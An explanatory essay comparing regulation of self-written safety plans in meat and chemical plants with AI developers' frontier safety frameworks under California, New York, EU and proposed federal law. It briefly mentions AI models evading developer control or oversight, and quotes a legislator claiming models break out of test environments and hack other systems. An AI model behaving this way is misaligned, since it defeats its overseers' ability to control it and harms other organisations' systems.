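# Judging whether an AI developer's self-written safety framework is adequate

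## Following a safety plan and having a good one

A frontier AI framework is a developer's written plan for assessing and reducing the risk that its highly capable AI model will cause, or help someone cause, a catastrophe. Laws in California, New York and the European Union require the largest developers to write such frameworks and follow them. Similar rules have required American chemical plants and refineries to write their own safety plans since 1992, and meat plants since the late 1990s. In each case, the government requires a plan but lets the company decide most of its contents.

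A regulator can check whether a firm complies with its safety plan, meaning that it does what the plan commits it to. Judging whether the plan is adequate is harder. A plan is adequate if following it would control the hazards it ought to control. A firm can therefore comply fully with an inadequate plan if the plan commits it to too little.

### Why a state lets firms write their own rules

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, worked out when this arrangement makes sense. They divide a firm's activity into planning, acting and output, and officials can intervene at any of these stages. Officials can prescribe equipment or working methods. They can set a result, such as a limit on workers' exposure to a chemical, and let the firm choose the method. Or they can order the firm to study its own hazards and write its own internal rules, which Coglianese and Lazer call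 management-based regulation.

Prescribing equipment works well when plants are alike and change slowly, and setting a required result works well when officials can measure it cheaply. Food processing meets neither condition. When the US Food and Drug Administration wrote rules for fruit juice alone, it noted that no two processors share the same ingredients, technique and premises. Inspectors cannot see or smell microbes, and perishable meat sometimes has to leave the plant before the laboratory results arrive. Chemical accidents are rare, and no laboratory test exists for them. But the people who run a plant know which step tends to go wrong, and requiring them to write a plan uses that knowledge for the public's benefit. Frontier AI looks like a similar case, since models change within months and nobody wants to wait for catastrophes to happen in order to measure them.

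But a firm can also keep what it knows to itself. Coglianese and Lazer use a small model to show why. Let *C* be the cost of planning and *M* the firm's net gain or loss from carrying out the measures that planning identifies. Before it plans, the firm knows only the expected value of *M*, *E(M)*.

- If *E(M)* exceeds *C* and *M* turns out positive, the firm plans and acts without any law.
- If *E(M)* is less than *C* but *M* would turn out positive, an order to plan is enough. Massachusetts built its Toxic Use Reduction Act on this theory. Firms must write a plan for using fewer toxic chemicals but need not carry it out, and about 80% of surveyed facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified.
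- If *E(M)* exceeds *C* but *M* turns out negative, the firm plans willingly and then stops, so the state has to enforce the doing.
- If *E(M)* is less than *C* and *M* is negative, the state has to enforce both. Coglianese and Lazer think this is probably the most common case, and they put food safety in it.

But enforcing the plan changes what the firm hopes to find. Suppose planning has a 10% chance of uncovering an improvement worth $1 million to the firm. Then *E(M)* is $100,000, and the firm will plan if planning costs less than that. Now add a 10% chance that planning uncovers a measure that benefits only the public, which the regulator will force the firm to spend $2 million on. *E(M)* falls to minus $100,000, and the firm would rather not plan. If the law requires it to plan anyway, it has a strong incentive to plan poorly or to leave the expensive measure out of the document. Coglianese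 and Lazer conclude that where officials cannot evaluate the planning, firms will tend to produce plans that minimise their own costs.

If a law only requires a firm to write a safety plan and follow it, the firm benefits from promising little, unless someone can reject the plan. *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations*, by Coglianese and Nash, describes the government as a "meta-regulator" that directs firms to regulate themselves but keeps the power to oversee the adequacy of their internal management.

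### How a meat plant's plan works

In the food industry, such a plan is called a Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP) plan. The Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), part of the US Department of Agriculture, enforces these plans for meat and poultry.

At a plant that sells ready-to-eat roast beef, for example, staff draw a flow chart of the process and ask at each step what could make the food unsafe. *Salmonella* on the raw beef is an obvious hazard. The plant must then name a critical control point, a step at which it can prevent the hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level. Here that step is cooking. Next, the plant sets a critical limit, a measurable value the step must meet. FSIS's *Guidebook for Preparation of HACCP Plans* gives the example of an internal temperature of 155°F (about 68°C) held for 22 seconds.

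Next, an employee or a recording thermometer monitors the temperature of the beef, and the record must show the actual figure rather than "OK". If a reading falls short, the plant takes the corrective action written in its plan. It finds and removes the cause, brings the cooking back under control, prevents a repeat, and keeps unsafe beef off the market. Usually this has to cover all the beef cooked since the last good reading, which might mean losing an hour's beef if the plant checks hourly, or holding the whole shift's production if it checks once a shift.

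The critical limit has arithmetic behind it. Food scientists measure a D-value, the time at a constant temperature that kills 90% of a given organism. If *N*₀ bacteria go into the oven, the number left after time *t* is

*N* = *N*₀ × 10^(−*t*/*D*).

Cooking for one D-value gives a "1-log reduction". The federal standard for roast beef is a 6.5-log reduction of *Salmonella*, which leaves about one bacterium in 3.2 million alive, or a treatment that the plant can show to be equally safe. If the D-value at some temperature were 4 seconds, the plant would need 26 seconds to reach 6.5 logs. The beef would look the same after 20 seconds, but that would give only 5 logs and leave about 32 times as many survivors.

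FSIS also requires the plant to validate its plan. The plant needs scientific support for the claim that the control works, and then measurements showing that it works in its own building with its own oven.

### Chemical plants and AI developers

Process safety management (PSM) is the chemical industry's counterpart. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, issued the rule in 1992, following the 1984 disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed more than 2,000 people. Its core is a process hazard analysis, in which a team examines what could go wrong with each process, what would happen if the safeguards failed, and what else the site should do. The employer then writes operating procedures for normal running and emergencies, certifies them every year, and audits its own compliance every three years. PSM requires equipment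 to comply with "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices" (RAGAGEP) rather than a general numerical limit like 155°F. According to OSHA's *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries* (2017), employers choose which practices to apply, and their own internal standards can count.

AI frameworks have much the same structure. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published voluntary ones in 2023 and 2024, before any law required them. A typical framework lists the kinds of catastrophe that concern the developer, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. For each, it sets a capability threshold, the level of model ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. It also describes the tests that should reveal when a model is near the threshold, the safeguards that then apply, and who inside the company decides. The threshold is roughly equivalent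 to the critical limit, and the tests to the thermometer. But somebody has to interpret a threshold such as "substantial help to a novice". And while years of laboratory work have established how many bacteria a given temperature kills, nobody has an equivalent of the D-value for converting a test score into a probability of disaster.

### Complete, followed, adequate, effective

Four questions about a plan are easy to run together.

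1. *Is it complete?* Does the document contain every element the law requires?
2. *Is it followed?* Does the firm do what the document commits it to? This is compliance.
3. *Is it adequate?* Would the plan control the hazards if the firm followed it?
4. *Is it effective?* Is harm in fact lower because of the plan?

The meat rules set separate requirements for what a plan contains, whether it is adequate and whether the plant follows it. The current regulation, *Hazard Analysis and HACCP Plan* in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), requires a plan to include hazards, control points, limits, monitoring, corrective actions, records and verification. An official can check that these are present without knowing any microbiology. A neighbouring section requires the plant to validate the plan's "adequacy" in controlling the hazards and to verify that it is implementing the plan.

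A plant can have a complete safety plan and follow it fully even though the plan is inadequate. The FSIS (2021) cooking guideline for meat and poultry lists combinations of time and temperature that kill enough *Salmonella*. When the inside of the meat reaches 158°F (70°C), the required kill is immediate, but FSIS found that some plants had used such figures as limits for the oven. Suppose a roast beef plant does this. Its plan is complete because it names the hazard, the control point and the limit, and the plant complies because workers log the oven at 158°F or above every hour without missing an entry. The plan is still inadequate because the middle of a roast heats more slowly than the air around it. If the oven is dry, the surface may also stay cooler than the air because evaporating moisture cools the meat.

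The plant's customers may come to no harm for a long time. Suppose, with invented figures, that each roast starts with 100 *Salmonella* cells and the plant's cooking achieves a 3-log reduction instead of 6.5. The expected number of survivors is 0.1 per roast, so roughly nine roasts in ten contain none. With the full 6.5 logs, about three roasts in 100,000 would contain a live cell. The faulty plant's roasts are thousands of times more likely to be contaminated, but most are still safe. Even when somebody falls ill, investigators struggle to trace the food to one plant. A clean record is therefore weak evidence that a plan is adequate, and it is weaker still when the harm is rarer.

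A plan can also fail when its limits are good. In 2016 and 2017, FSIS handled five recalls of undercooked ready-to-eat poultry from plants whose records showed they had met their limit of 160°F or 165°F. Investigators found, among other things, that workers had measured pieces that were not in the coldest spot, or had averaged several readings. One piece at 150°F and another at 180°F average 165°F, so the plant would ship the cooler piece even though it was below the limit. A regulator who only compared the logs with the limit would have found nothing wrong. This is why the meat rules also test whether the monitoring, record-keeping and corrective actions are adequate.

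Some plans also look too weak but seem to do no harm. Older FSIS guidance lets plants cook poultry rolls to 160°F without holding them there. Newer research suggests that poultry needs between 13.7 and 26.9 seconds at that temperature, depending on the species and fat content. FSIS knows of no outbreak that resulted from the older guidance. It explains that the meat may well stay at 160°F for long enough while a worker takes its temperature, so the food may be safe because of a delay that the plan doesn't require.

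Officials who can answer one of the four questions may be unable to answer the next. According to Coglianese and Lazer, Congress's audit office found in 2002 that government inspectors in meat plants could judge whether a plant was following its plan but not whether the plan was well designed. When Department of Agriculture reviewers examined 47 plants in depth, they found significant violations in 44, and in 42 of those the hazard analysis was incomplete, even though inspectors had been watching those plants every day.

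### What to measure a plan against

An official needs something to compare a plan with before calling it inadequate. Coglianese and Lazer end by noting that the conditions that stop governments from prescribing technology or results also make it hard for them to define good management. Five standards are available, and each works in some situations and fails in others.

An official can judge a plan **against its own goal** by asking whether its measures would achieve it. This test needs no outside standard, and the firm can hardly complain that the goal is unreasonable. It works best when the goal is specific. FSIS advises meat plants to state the log reduction that their cooking should achieve. If FSIS cannot work out the figure, it may decide that the plant lacks support for its decisions. But given the incentives described above, a firm held only to its own goals will choose modest or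 vague ones. If an AI developer promises "appropriate" safeguards, an official has almost nothing to compare them with.

A regulator can fix the outcome that a safety plan must achieve, as the 6.5-log standard does. In the 1970s and 1980s, federal rules set the time, temperature and humidity for cooking roast beef. FSIS later replaced those instructions with required reductions in *Salmonella* and let each plant choose its method, but the plant's critical limits must now be strict enough to meet any standard that applies. The appeal of this approach is that one number applies to every firm, however it cooks.

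Choosing the number takes knowledge of the hazard, though. FSIS set a higher figure for poultry, 7 logs, because its national surveys had found more *Salmonella* in raw poultry than in raw meat. No comparable survey exists for the dangerous abilities of AI models. Meeting a fixed target can also leave a hazard that the target does not measure. If beef warms up too slowly, the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* can produce a toxin that remains after cooking has killed every *Salmonella* cell, so FSIS recommends a separate limit of six hours between 50°F and 130°F.

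**Recognised industry practice.** Engineers often know what good work looks like long before legislators do, and they write it down. One code that OSHA cites for refineries forbids, with narrow exceptions, any stop valve between a pressure vessel and its relief device, because a closed valve there could let the vessel burst. An inspector can check this by looking at the pipes. A standard this precise is probably the most useful aid to judging adequacy. But it requires an industry that has had time to agree, and someone other than the firm to decide which practice counts, an issue OSHA and a refiner later litigated.

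Accepted practice can also extend beyond the evidence for it. For years meat plants relied on cooking guidance that FSIS had published in 1999. Parts of it were vague, and plants misunderstood or overlooked other parts. According to FSIS, plants came to cite it for many more products than it was meant for. The agency revised the guidance in 2017 and again in 2021, and from 14 December 2022 it expected plants that relied on the old versions to adopt the new one or find other scientific support. A plan could lose its justification even if its text stayed the same. Research on some common cooking methods was still missing, so FSIS let plants keep using older parameters for them until someone did it. AI developers' practices are much newer, and only a handful of companies have any.

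British safety law tests whether a risk is **as low as reasonably practicable**, usually shortened to ALARP. The classic statement of the test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner who died when an unsupported roadway collapsed. An employer may refuse a precaution only if the sacrifice it requires is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would avert. In symbols, the employer must adopt a precaution of cost *C* unless *C* is greater than *k* × *B*, where *B* is the value of the risk reduction and *k* is a factor well above 1.

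ALARP directs attention to the precautions a firm left out, and it automatically becomes stricter as precautions get cheaper. But *B*, the value of the risk reduction, can be hard to estimate. Suppose a $10 million safeguard protects against a disaster that would cost $10 billion. If it lowers the yearly chance of disaster by one in a hundred, it is worth $100 million a year and the firm must adopt it. If it lowers the chance by one in 100,000, it is worth $100,000 a year and the firm may well be able to refuse. Engineers can tell these cases apart for a pump with decades of failure records, but honest experts could arrive at either figure for a catastrophe that has never happened, and the firm usually makes the first estimate.

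**Reasonable care.** Negligence law asks what a sensible person would have done in the firm's position. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula, under which a party is negligent if it fails to take a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of the harm times its size. Unlike ALARP, the formula gives no extra weight to safety. Similarly, HACCP requires a plant to control any hazard for which a "prudent establishment" would set controls, either because the hazard has occurred before or because there is a reasonable possibility that it will. FSIS adds that a past occurrence at any plant making that type of product counts, even if the firm has never had one itself.

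Under the reasonable care test, unlike one based on recognised practice, a court can find that a whole industry has been careless. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case about tugs that lost their barges in a storm, Hand's court held the tugs' owner at fault for sending them out without working radios, although most tugs had none. But courts mostly apply the test after somebody has suffered a loss, one case at a time and with the benefit of hindsight, so a developer writing a framework today learns little from it about which safeguards would be enough. A prudent AI developer also has very little history of other developers' failures to learn from, while a prudent meat plant can study a long history of outbreaks at other plants.

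## What AI laws let a regulator say about a framework

California's legislators adopted none of these standards in Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the first American law on frontier AI frameworks. The bill became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

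SB 53 requires each large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

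### Ten topics and the word "approaches"

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the law, contains a list of ten topics. A developer must describe how it "approaches" each of them:

1. incorporating national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices
2. defining and assessing the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk
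3. applying mitigations based on those assessments
4. reviewing the assessments, and the adequacy of the mitigations, when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the mitigations
6. revisiting and updating the framework
7. protecting unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft or tampering
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
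9. setting up internal governance so that staff carry out these processes
10. managing the risks of using its own models in-house, including the risk that a model gets around oversight

The word "approaches" makes adequacy hard to judge. Suppose a developer writes, on the fifth topic, "We consult outside assessors when our safety team believes this would be useful." That describes an approach, but if the safety team never finds it useful, the developer can keep its promise without ever hiring an assessor. California's Attorney General could object to a framework that left out third parties, because the law penalises failure to publish "a compliant document", but would struggle to find anything unlawful in that sentence. The fourth topic does mention "adequacy", but the developer reviews it, and the thresholds in the second topic are whichever ones the developer uses.

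In *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection told legislators that the bill was "very light-touch" and "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. Developers only had to explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. Taken literally, "whether" would let a developer report that it does nothing about a topic.

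An attorney general could still find some support in the law for challenging a weak framework. The law defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, and a document that only states good intentions arguably contains no protocols. The legislature also found that safety depends partly on developers taking "due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks, and it told courts to read the law liberally. But a legislative finding doesn't create a duty by itself, and a court that consulted the committee's analysis would learn that legislators had chosen not to set a standard. Such a challenge would probably succeed only against a nearly empty document.

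The state can examine a framework's quality more directly when the developer makes claims about it. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models or about how the developer manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead the public about whether it follows its framework. The law exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances.

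If a developer announced that its safeguards stop almost every request for help with a biological weapon, when its own tests had just shown that they stop half, the good-faith exception wouldn't protect it. If it had instead run one weak test and sincerely believed the result, a court would have to judge the test to decide whether relying on it was reasonable. A court applying the ban may therefore have to assess technical quality, but only for claims the developer chooses to make, and a nervous developer can claim less.

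Only the Attorney General can sue under SB 53, and the penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill had a $10 million maximum and required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped both in response to opponents. No official has to approve a framework or even read one. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation warned in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions, because the law has no systematic way to check compliance.

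A fair defence of SB 53 is that it was written for a different purpose. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), describes it as a way to gather evidence about AI risks so that later policies can be better. According to the report, the state trusts developers to design their own risk management because they hold much of the expertise, and then checks what they disclose. The report lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make. More detail would help outsiders, but a detailed framework can still be inadequate, as was the detailed plan of the roast beef plant that measured the temperature of its oven.

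### The standard New York had and gave up

New York briefly had a law that came much closer to a test of adequacy. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, on the condition that legislators amend it. The original text required each large developer to have a "safety and security protocol". By definition, this had to describe reasonable protections and procedures that, "if successfully implemented would appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm". A similar clause covered cybersecurity. The developer also had to describe its testing in detail and put appropriate safeguards in place before deployment.

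That definition is almost word for word a test of adequacy. An official could have told a developer that its document was not the one the law required, because even following it fully would not appropriately reduce the risk. The official would still have had to persuade a judge about what "appropriately" means, without a number like the 6.5-log figure for *Salmonella*. But the developer could not have won merely by showing that it did what its document said.

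Hochul signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The amendments also removed an outright ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The law firm Cooley's comparison, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), sets out the changes.

| | RAISE Act as first signed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Required document | Protocol with protections that would "appropriately" reduce risk | Framework describing how the developer handles California's topics |
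| Release of a model | Unlawful if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No restriction based on risk |
| Independent audit | Every year | None |
| Size of harm | 100 or more people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damages | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Developers covered | More than $5 million in computing costs on one model and $100 million in total | More than $500 million in annual revenue |
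| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It may turn out stronger than California's in one respect, because a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee it and can write rules. Cooley notes that California's law has no similar grant of authority. The office could, for example, require developers to publish their thresholds in a form that outsiders can test. It is much less certain that the office could reject a detailed framework for being weak, because a developer's lawyers would point out that legislators removed the word "appropriately" from the law.

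Large developers will also have to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement covers company names, addresses, owners and contacts but not safety, so it does not serve as a safety licence.

Illinois has followed with Senate Bill 315, which Singer, Ziosi and colleagues count among the schemes that SB 53 inspired. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points to an emerging consensus on making developers publish and implement safety frameworks. The states have not agreed on what would make a framework good enough.

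### Europe's "state of the art"

European officials have far better grounds than California's for calling a developer's work inadequate. The EU's AI Act places special duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes a model has if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", to assess and mitigate systemic risks, to report serious incidents and to ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. The duty to mitigate goes further than California's law, which requires a developer to describe its approach to mitigation.

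The requirement to write a safety framework comes from the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Article 55 of the EU AI Act does not mention a framework. Signing the Code is voluntary, and developers that sign can use it to show that they comply with Article 55. Developers that don't sign must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses.

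Signatories to the Code promise to adopt a "state-of-the-art" framework. They must define measurable tiers of risk, explain and justify which risks they would accept, allow a safety margin, and go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable. At least once a year, they must also check both whether the framework's measures are appropriate for the risks (adequacy, in the Code's terms) and whether the company has followed them (adherence).

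Suppose three developers test for dangerous biological knowledge by first training their models not to refuse, so they can see what the models would do for someone who had defeated their safeguards. A fourth developer just asks its model dangerous questions, counts the refusals and reports a low risk. Because the fourth developer's framework describes this test and its staff perform it faithfully, California's Attorney General would have little to object to. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU rules, could cite the other three developers' tests and published research to conclude that the fourth developer's evaluation does not reflect the state of the art.

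The Code defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond the best practice that developers themselves accept. In principle, this lets the AI Office criticise the whole industry for lagging behind researchers, as Learned Hand's court criticised tugboat owners for lacking radios. The standard also advances with the field, without new legislation. But it measures a developer against what somebody already knows how to do. If every known safeguard fails against a skilled attacker, a developer could adopt the best one and still leave the danger in place.

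Under the Code, a measure is "appropriate" only if it is suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating the risk. The AI Office could therefore find that even the best available safeguard is not appropriate if it doesn't work. To do so, the Office would need its own view of how much protection is enough, which it can't get by looking at what competitors do. A developer would contest that judgment much harder than a finding that its tests were out of date.

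The AI Office has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) lists three of them. Article 91 lets it demand documents, Article 92 lets it evaluate models itself, and Article 93 lets it request corrective measures. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can request mitigations under Article 93, and can also restrict a model's sale or have the developer withdraw it. The developer may offer commitments during talks, and the Commission can make these binding, which is one way to strengthen a weak promise later.

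Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can impose a fine for breaching the Act or disobeying its orders, but not for breaching the Code as such. It must, however, take commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount.

Martino Lena argues that developers still partly decide what compliance and safety mean, including which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing, and that nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. Under the Code, for example, each signatory proposes its own criteria for acceptable risk. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. This would help an official find where two developers differ, but not determine which of them is right.

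### Three federal bills

By early December 2026, Congress had three serious AI proposals before it, none of them law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The proposals differ widely in what the regulator could hold a developer to.

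Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. It relies on independent verification organisations and sets no binding federal safety standards. Under this bill, a regulator could stop a dangerous model but would probably have to argue case by case about what counts as good practice. An earlier version, which Trahan introduced with Representative Jay Obernolte in July, would have taken precedence over new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure, according to the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI).

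Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also uses independent verifiers, but it would require approval before a developer can release an advanced model. Under a licensing system like this, the developer has to satisfy the regulator, so an unclear framework could prevent it from releasing its model. Under SB 53, an unclear framework is a problem for the state, which has to show that a developer did something wrong.

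The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, goes furthest. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and government evaluators inside the companies would test them before internal or external deployment. The Commerce Secretary could block a release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could make a company set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three but complain that most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect. A model released today would be several generations old by then.

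In September, senators were considering a draft bill that combined power to block unsafe models with a duty of care for AI firms, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. That duty would let courts apply the reasonable care test to frameworks. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

### Should the government write the standard?

Congresswoman Sara Jacobs argues for government-set standards in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). "No industry gets to police itself," she says, complaining that "the companies write their own rules" while their models break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems. Maloy, a Republican, argues that developers should be able to show they have done the necessary preparation before a powerful system goes into wide use.

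A shared standard also helps careful developers. Under SB 53, a company that tests for three months and a rival that tests for three days may both be fully compliant, but the rival reaches customers first. ARI wants independent assurance in addition to government standards, to confirm that developers meet the standards and that the standards work. Checking the standards themselves matters because officials can write bad ones, as companies can.

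The argument for flexibility starts from what Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma": a government that acts too early may entrench policies that don't work, and one that waits may leave society exposed. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that supports the FRONTIER Act, said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that "trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work." He would prefer a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes.

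Food regulation gives this argument some support. FSIS had to keep revising its cooking guidance, even though cooking meat is much older and better understood than AI. A list of AI tests written into law in 2024 would probably be useless by now.

This is a good reason to keep technical details out of a statute, but a much weaker reason to stop officials from rejecting a bad framework. The original RAISE Act's definition listed no tests and required only that protections would appropriately reduce the risk, and the EU's "state of the art" standard changes as researchers learn more. The stronger objection to such wording is that officials may lack the knowledge to apply it well. A regulator that misjudges a framework could needlessly delay a useful model or, worse, approve a dangerous one and lead people to think it is safe. Anyone who expects officials to be badly outmatched has some reason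 to prefer California's modest law, at least until the state has gathered more evidence.

### Why a duty to comply rewards weak promises

The firm in Coglianese and Lazer's model had reason to leave expensive measures out of its plan. A duty to comply with one's own framework creates a similar problem in the wording. Let *F* be the fine and *p* the chance that the developer breaks its promise in a given year and the state proves it. If the state can fine only broken promises, then

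expected penalty = *F* × *p*.

Suppose one developer makes a precise promise, "An outside laboratory will test every new model for four weeks before release," and another makes a vague one, "We will conduct the testing we consider appropriate before release." To use invented figures, the first developer might have a 20% chance of being caught cutting a test short during a hectic launch. The second might have a 1% chance of being caught breaking its promise, because the state would have to prove that it did less testing than it considered appropriate.

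With California's maximum fine of $1 million, the precise promise costs the developer an expected $200,000 a year in fines and the vague one $10,000. Being vague therefore saves the developer an expected $190,000 a year, even if it plans to do the same testing either way.

That saving is less than 0.04% of revenue for even the smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer, so it is implausible that it drives anyone's safety policy. Raising the fine would strengthen the incentive to be vague if the fine still applied only to broken promises. Suppose a company with a turnover of $20 billion faced a fine of 3% of turnover, or $600 million. Its expected fine would be $120 million a year with the precise promise and $6 million with the vague one, so it would save $114 million a year by being vague.

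What helps is a chance of losing for having a bad framework. Call this chance *q*, and suppose for simplicity that the state can impose the same fine for an inadequate framework as for a broken promise. Then

expected penalty = *F* × (*p* + *q*).

If the precise framework has a 2% chance of being inadequate and the vague one a 30% chance, the totals are 22% and 31%. With a $1 million fine, the precise developer expects to pay $220,000 and the vague one $310,000. Vagueness lowers the expected fine only if it lowers *p* by more than it raises *q*. The size of the fine changes the amount at stake but not which promise is cheaper. On this reasoning, New York weakened its law more by deleting "appropriately" and the ban on unreasonably risky releases than by cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

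A licensing law would instead work by delaying developers. If being refused a license costs a developer $50 million in lost sales, and a vague framework makes refusal 30 percentage points more likely, the expected cost of the vagueness is $15 million.

Some lawyers may think this way. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, advised companies to "think carefully before making voluntary commitments" and to check that these match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. A lawyer would say the same to a client whose promises might become evidence, although the advice covers commitments in general and checking for consistency is sensible in any case.

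### Why developers may still promise more

The sum above leaves out motives other than avoiding fines. Leading developers published frameworks when nobody could fine them. Possible reasons include customers who want reassurance, staff who would leave a reckless company, and founders who worry about catastrophe. An expected fine of $200,000 won't make such a company rewrite its safety policy, but it may give the legal department more influence over the drafting.

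Publication makes weak promises visible. Under SB 53, a large developer must summarise its catastrophic risk assessments and their results when it deploys a new frontier model, and outsiders can compare those summaries with a competitor's. If the developer materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so a company that has promised four weeks of outside testing can't quietly cut this to one. But the same rule makes a cautious company hesitate to promise four weeks in the first place.

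Employees can report danger as well as breaches of a company's safety framework. SB 53 protects staff who work on critical safety risks if they reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They can report this to the Attorney General even if the company has fully followed its framework. New York's original law also protected employees who raised safety concerns, but the amended version dropped that section.

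A weak framework may also cost a developer money after an accident. SB 53's duties add to a developer's other legal duties, so a company that follows its own framework can still be sued for negligence. Suppose a vague framework leads to worse safeguards, which raise the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster by one in 5,000. If a court made the developer pay in full, its expected liability would rise by $200,000 a year, slightly more than the $190,000 it saved in expected fines. But victims would first have to prove that the weak safeguards caused their loss, and a developer can't pay more than it has.

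Developers that sell in Europe have a further reason to write a solid framework. If a company uses one framework everywhere, California's Attorney General can also enforce the commitments the company makes to satisfy the AI Office. A company can avoid this by writing a separate, thinner one for California.

Finally, weak frameworks give legislators a reason to write the rules themselves. Jacobs already argues for federal standards on the grounds that companies write their own rules, and developers who don't want those standards could try to show that self-written frameworks work. But a stricter law would bind every developer, including those with good frameworks. A company that makes a vague promise therefore gets all the benefit of the vagueness but bears only part of the burden if Congress passes such a law.

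## How officials review a plan on paper

California's Attorney General has no set routine for reading an AI developer's framework. The US meat inspectorate, FSIS, has one for HACCP plans, called the Hazard Analysis Verification task. *Performance of the Hazard Analysis Verification Task* (FSIS, 2018) contains the instructions for inspectors.

Once a quarter, an inspector who already works at the plant takes one of its HACCP plans and checks it against the evidence that the plant keeps on file. If the plant has several plans, the inspector picks a different one each quarter, starting with slaughter, which FSIS ranks as the highest priority. The inspector then works through eight steps:

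1. Compare the flowchart with what happens on the production floor. If the plant reworks meat or takes back returned products, the chart should show it.
2. Read the hazard analysis. It must cover every step of production, and the inspector compares its hazards with an FSIS guide to the ones that usually arise at each step.
3. Take each hazard that the plant considers "reasonably likely to occur" and find the critical control point for it. The plant needs documents that justify the control point, the critical limit and how often staff check it.
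4. Take each hazard that the plant considers *not* reasonably likely to occur and find out why. The reason is often a hygiene or purchasing programme.
5. Check that the plant has copies of all the documents its hazard analysis relies on.
6. Check that the plant has validated the system, with both scientific support and data from its own production.
7. Check that the plant reassessed its plan in the last calendar year, and whenever a change such as a new recipe could have affected the hazards.
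8. Record the result, and take any doubts to a supervisor.

For the third step, FSIS gives the example of a plant that treats its product with an antimicrobial solution and sets a critical limit on the solution's concentration. The plant's file contains a memo explaining why it chose this control, the scientific article behind the choice, and a test kit manufacturer's method for measuring the concentration. The file also explains that the plant measures once a day because staff mix the solution daily, and verifies the result once a week because past records show steady control. An inspector can follow this reasoning without being a microbiologist.

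FSIS doesn't specify how detailed a hazard analysis must be. A plant may write "pathogens" without naming any, as long as its supporting documents show that it considered the specific ones that threaten its products.

### When a gap becomes a violation

Some gaps are violations in themselves, which FSIS calls noncompliance. Others only give the inspector a reason to ask for help.

| What the inspector finds | What follows |
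|---|---|
| No control point for a hazard that the plant itself considers likely | Noncompliance |
| No document supporting a critical limit | Noncompliance |
| No copy of a study that the hazard analysis cites | Noncompliance |
| No data from the plant's own production | Noncompliance |
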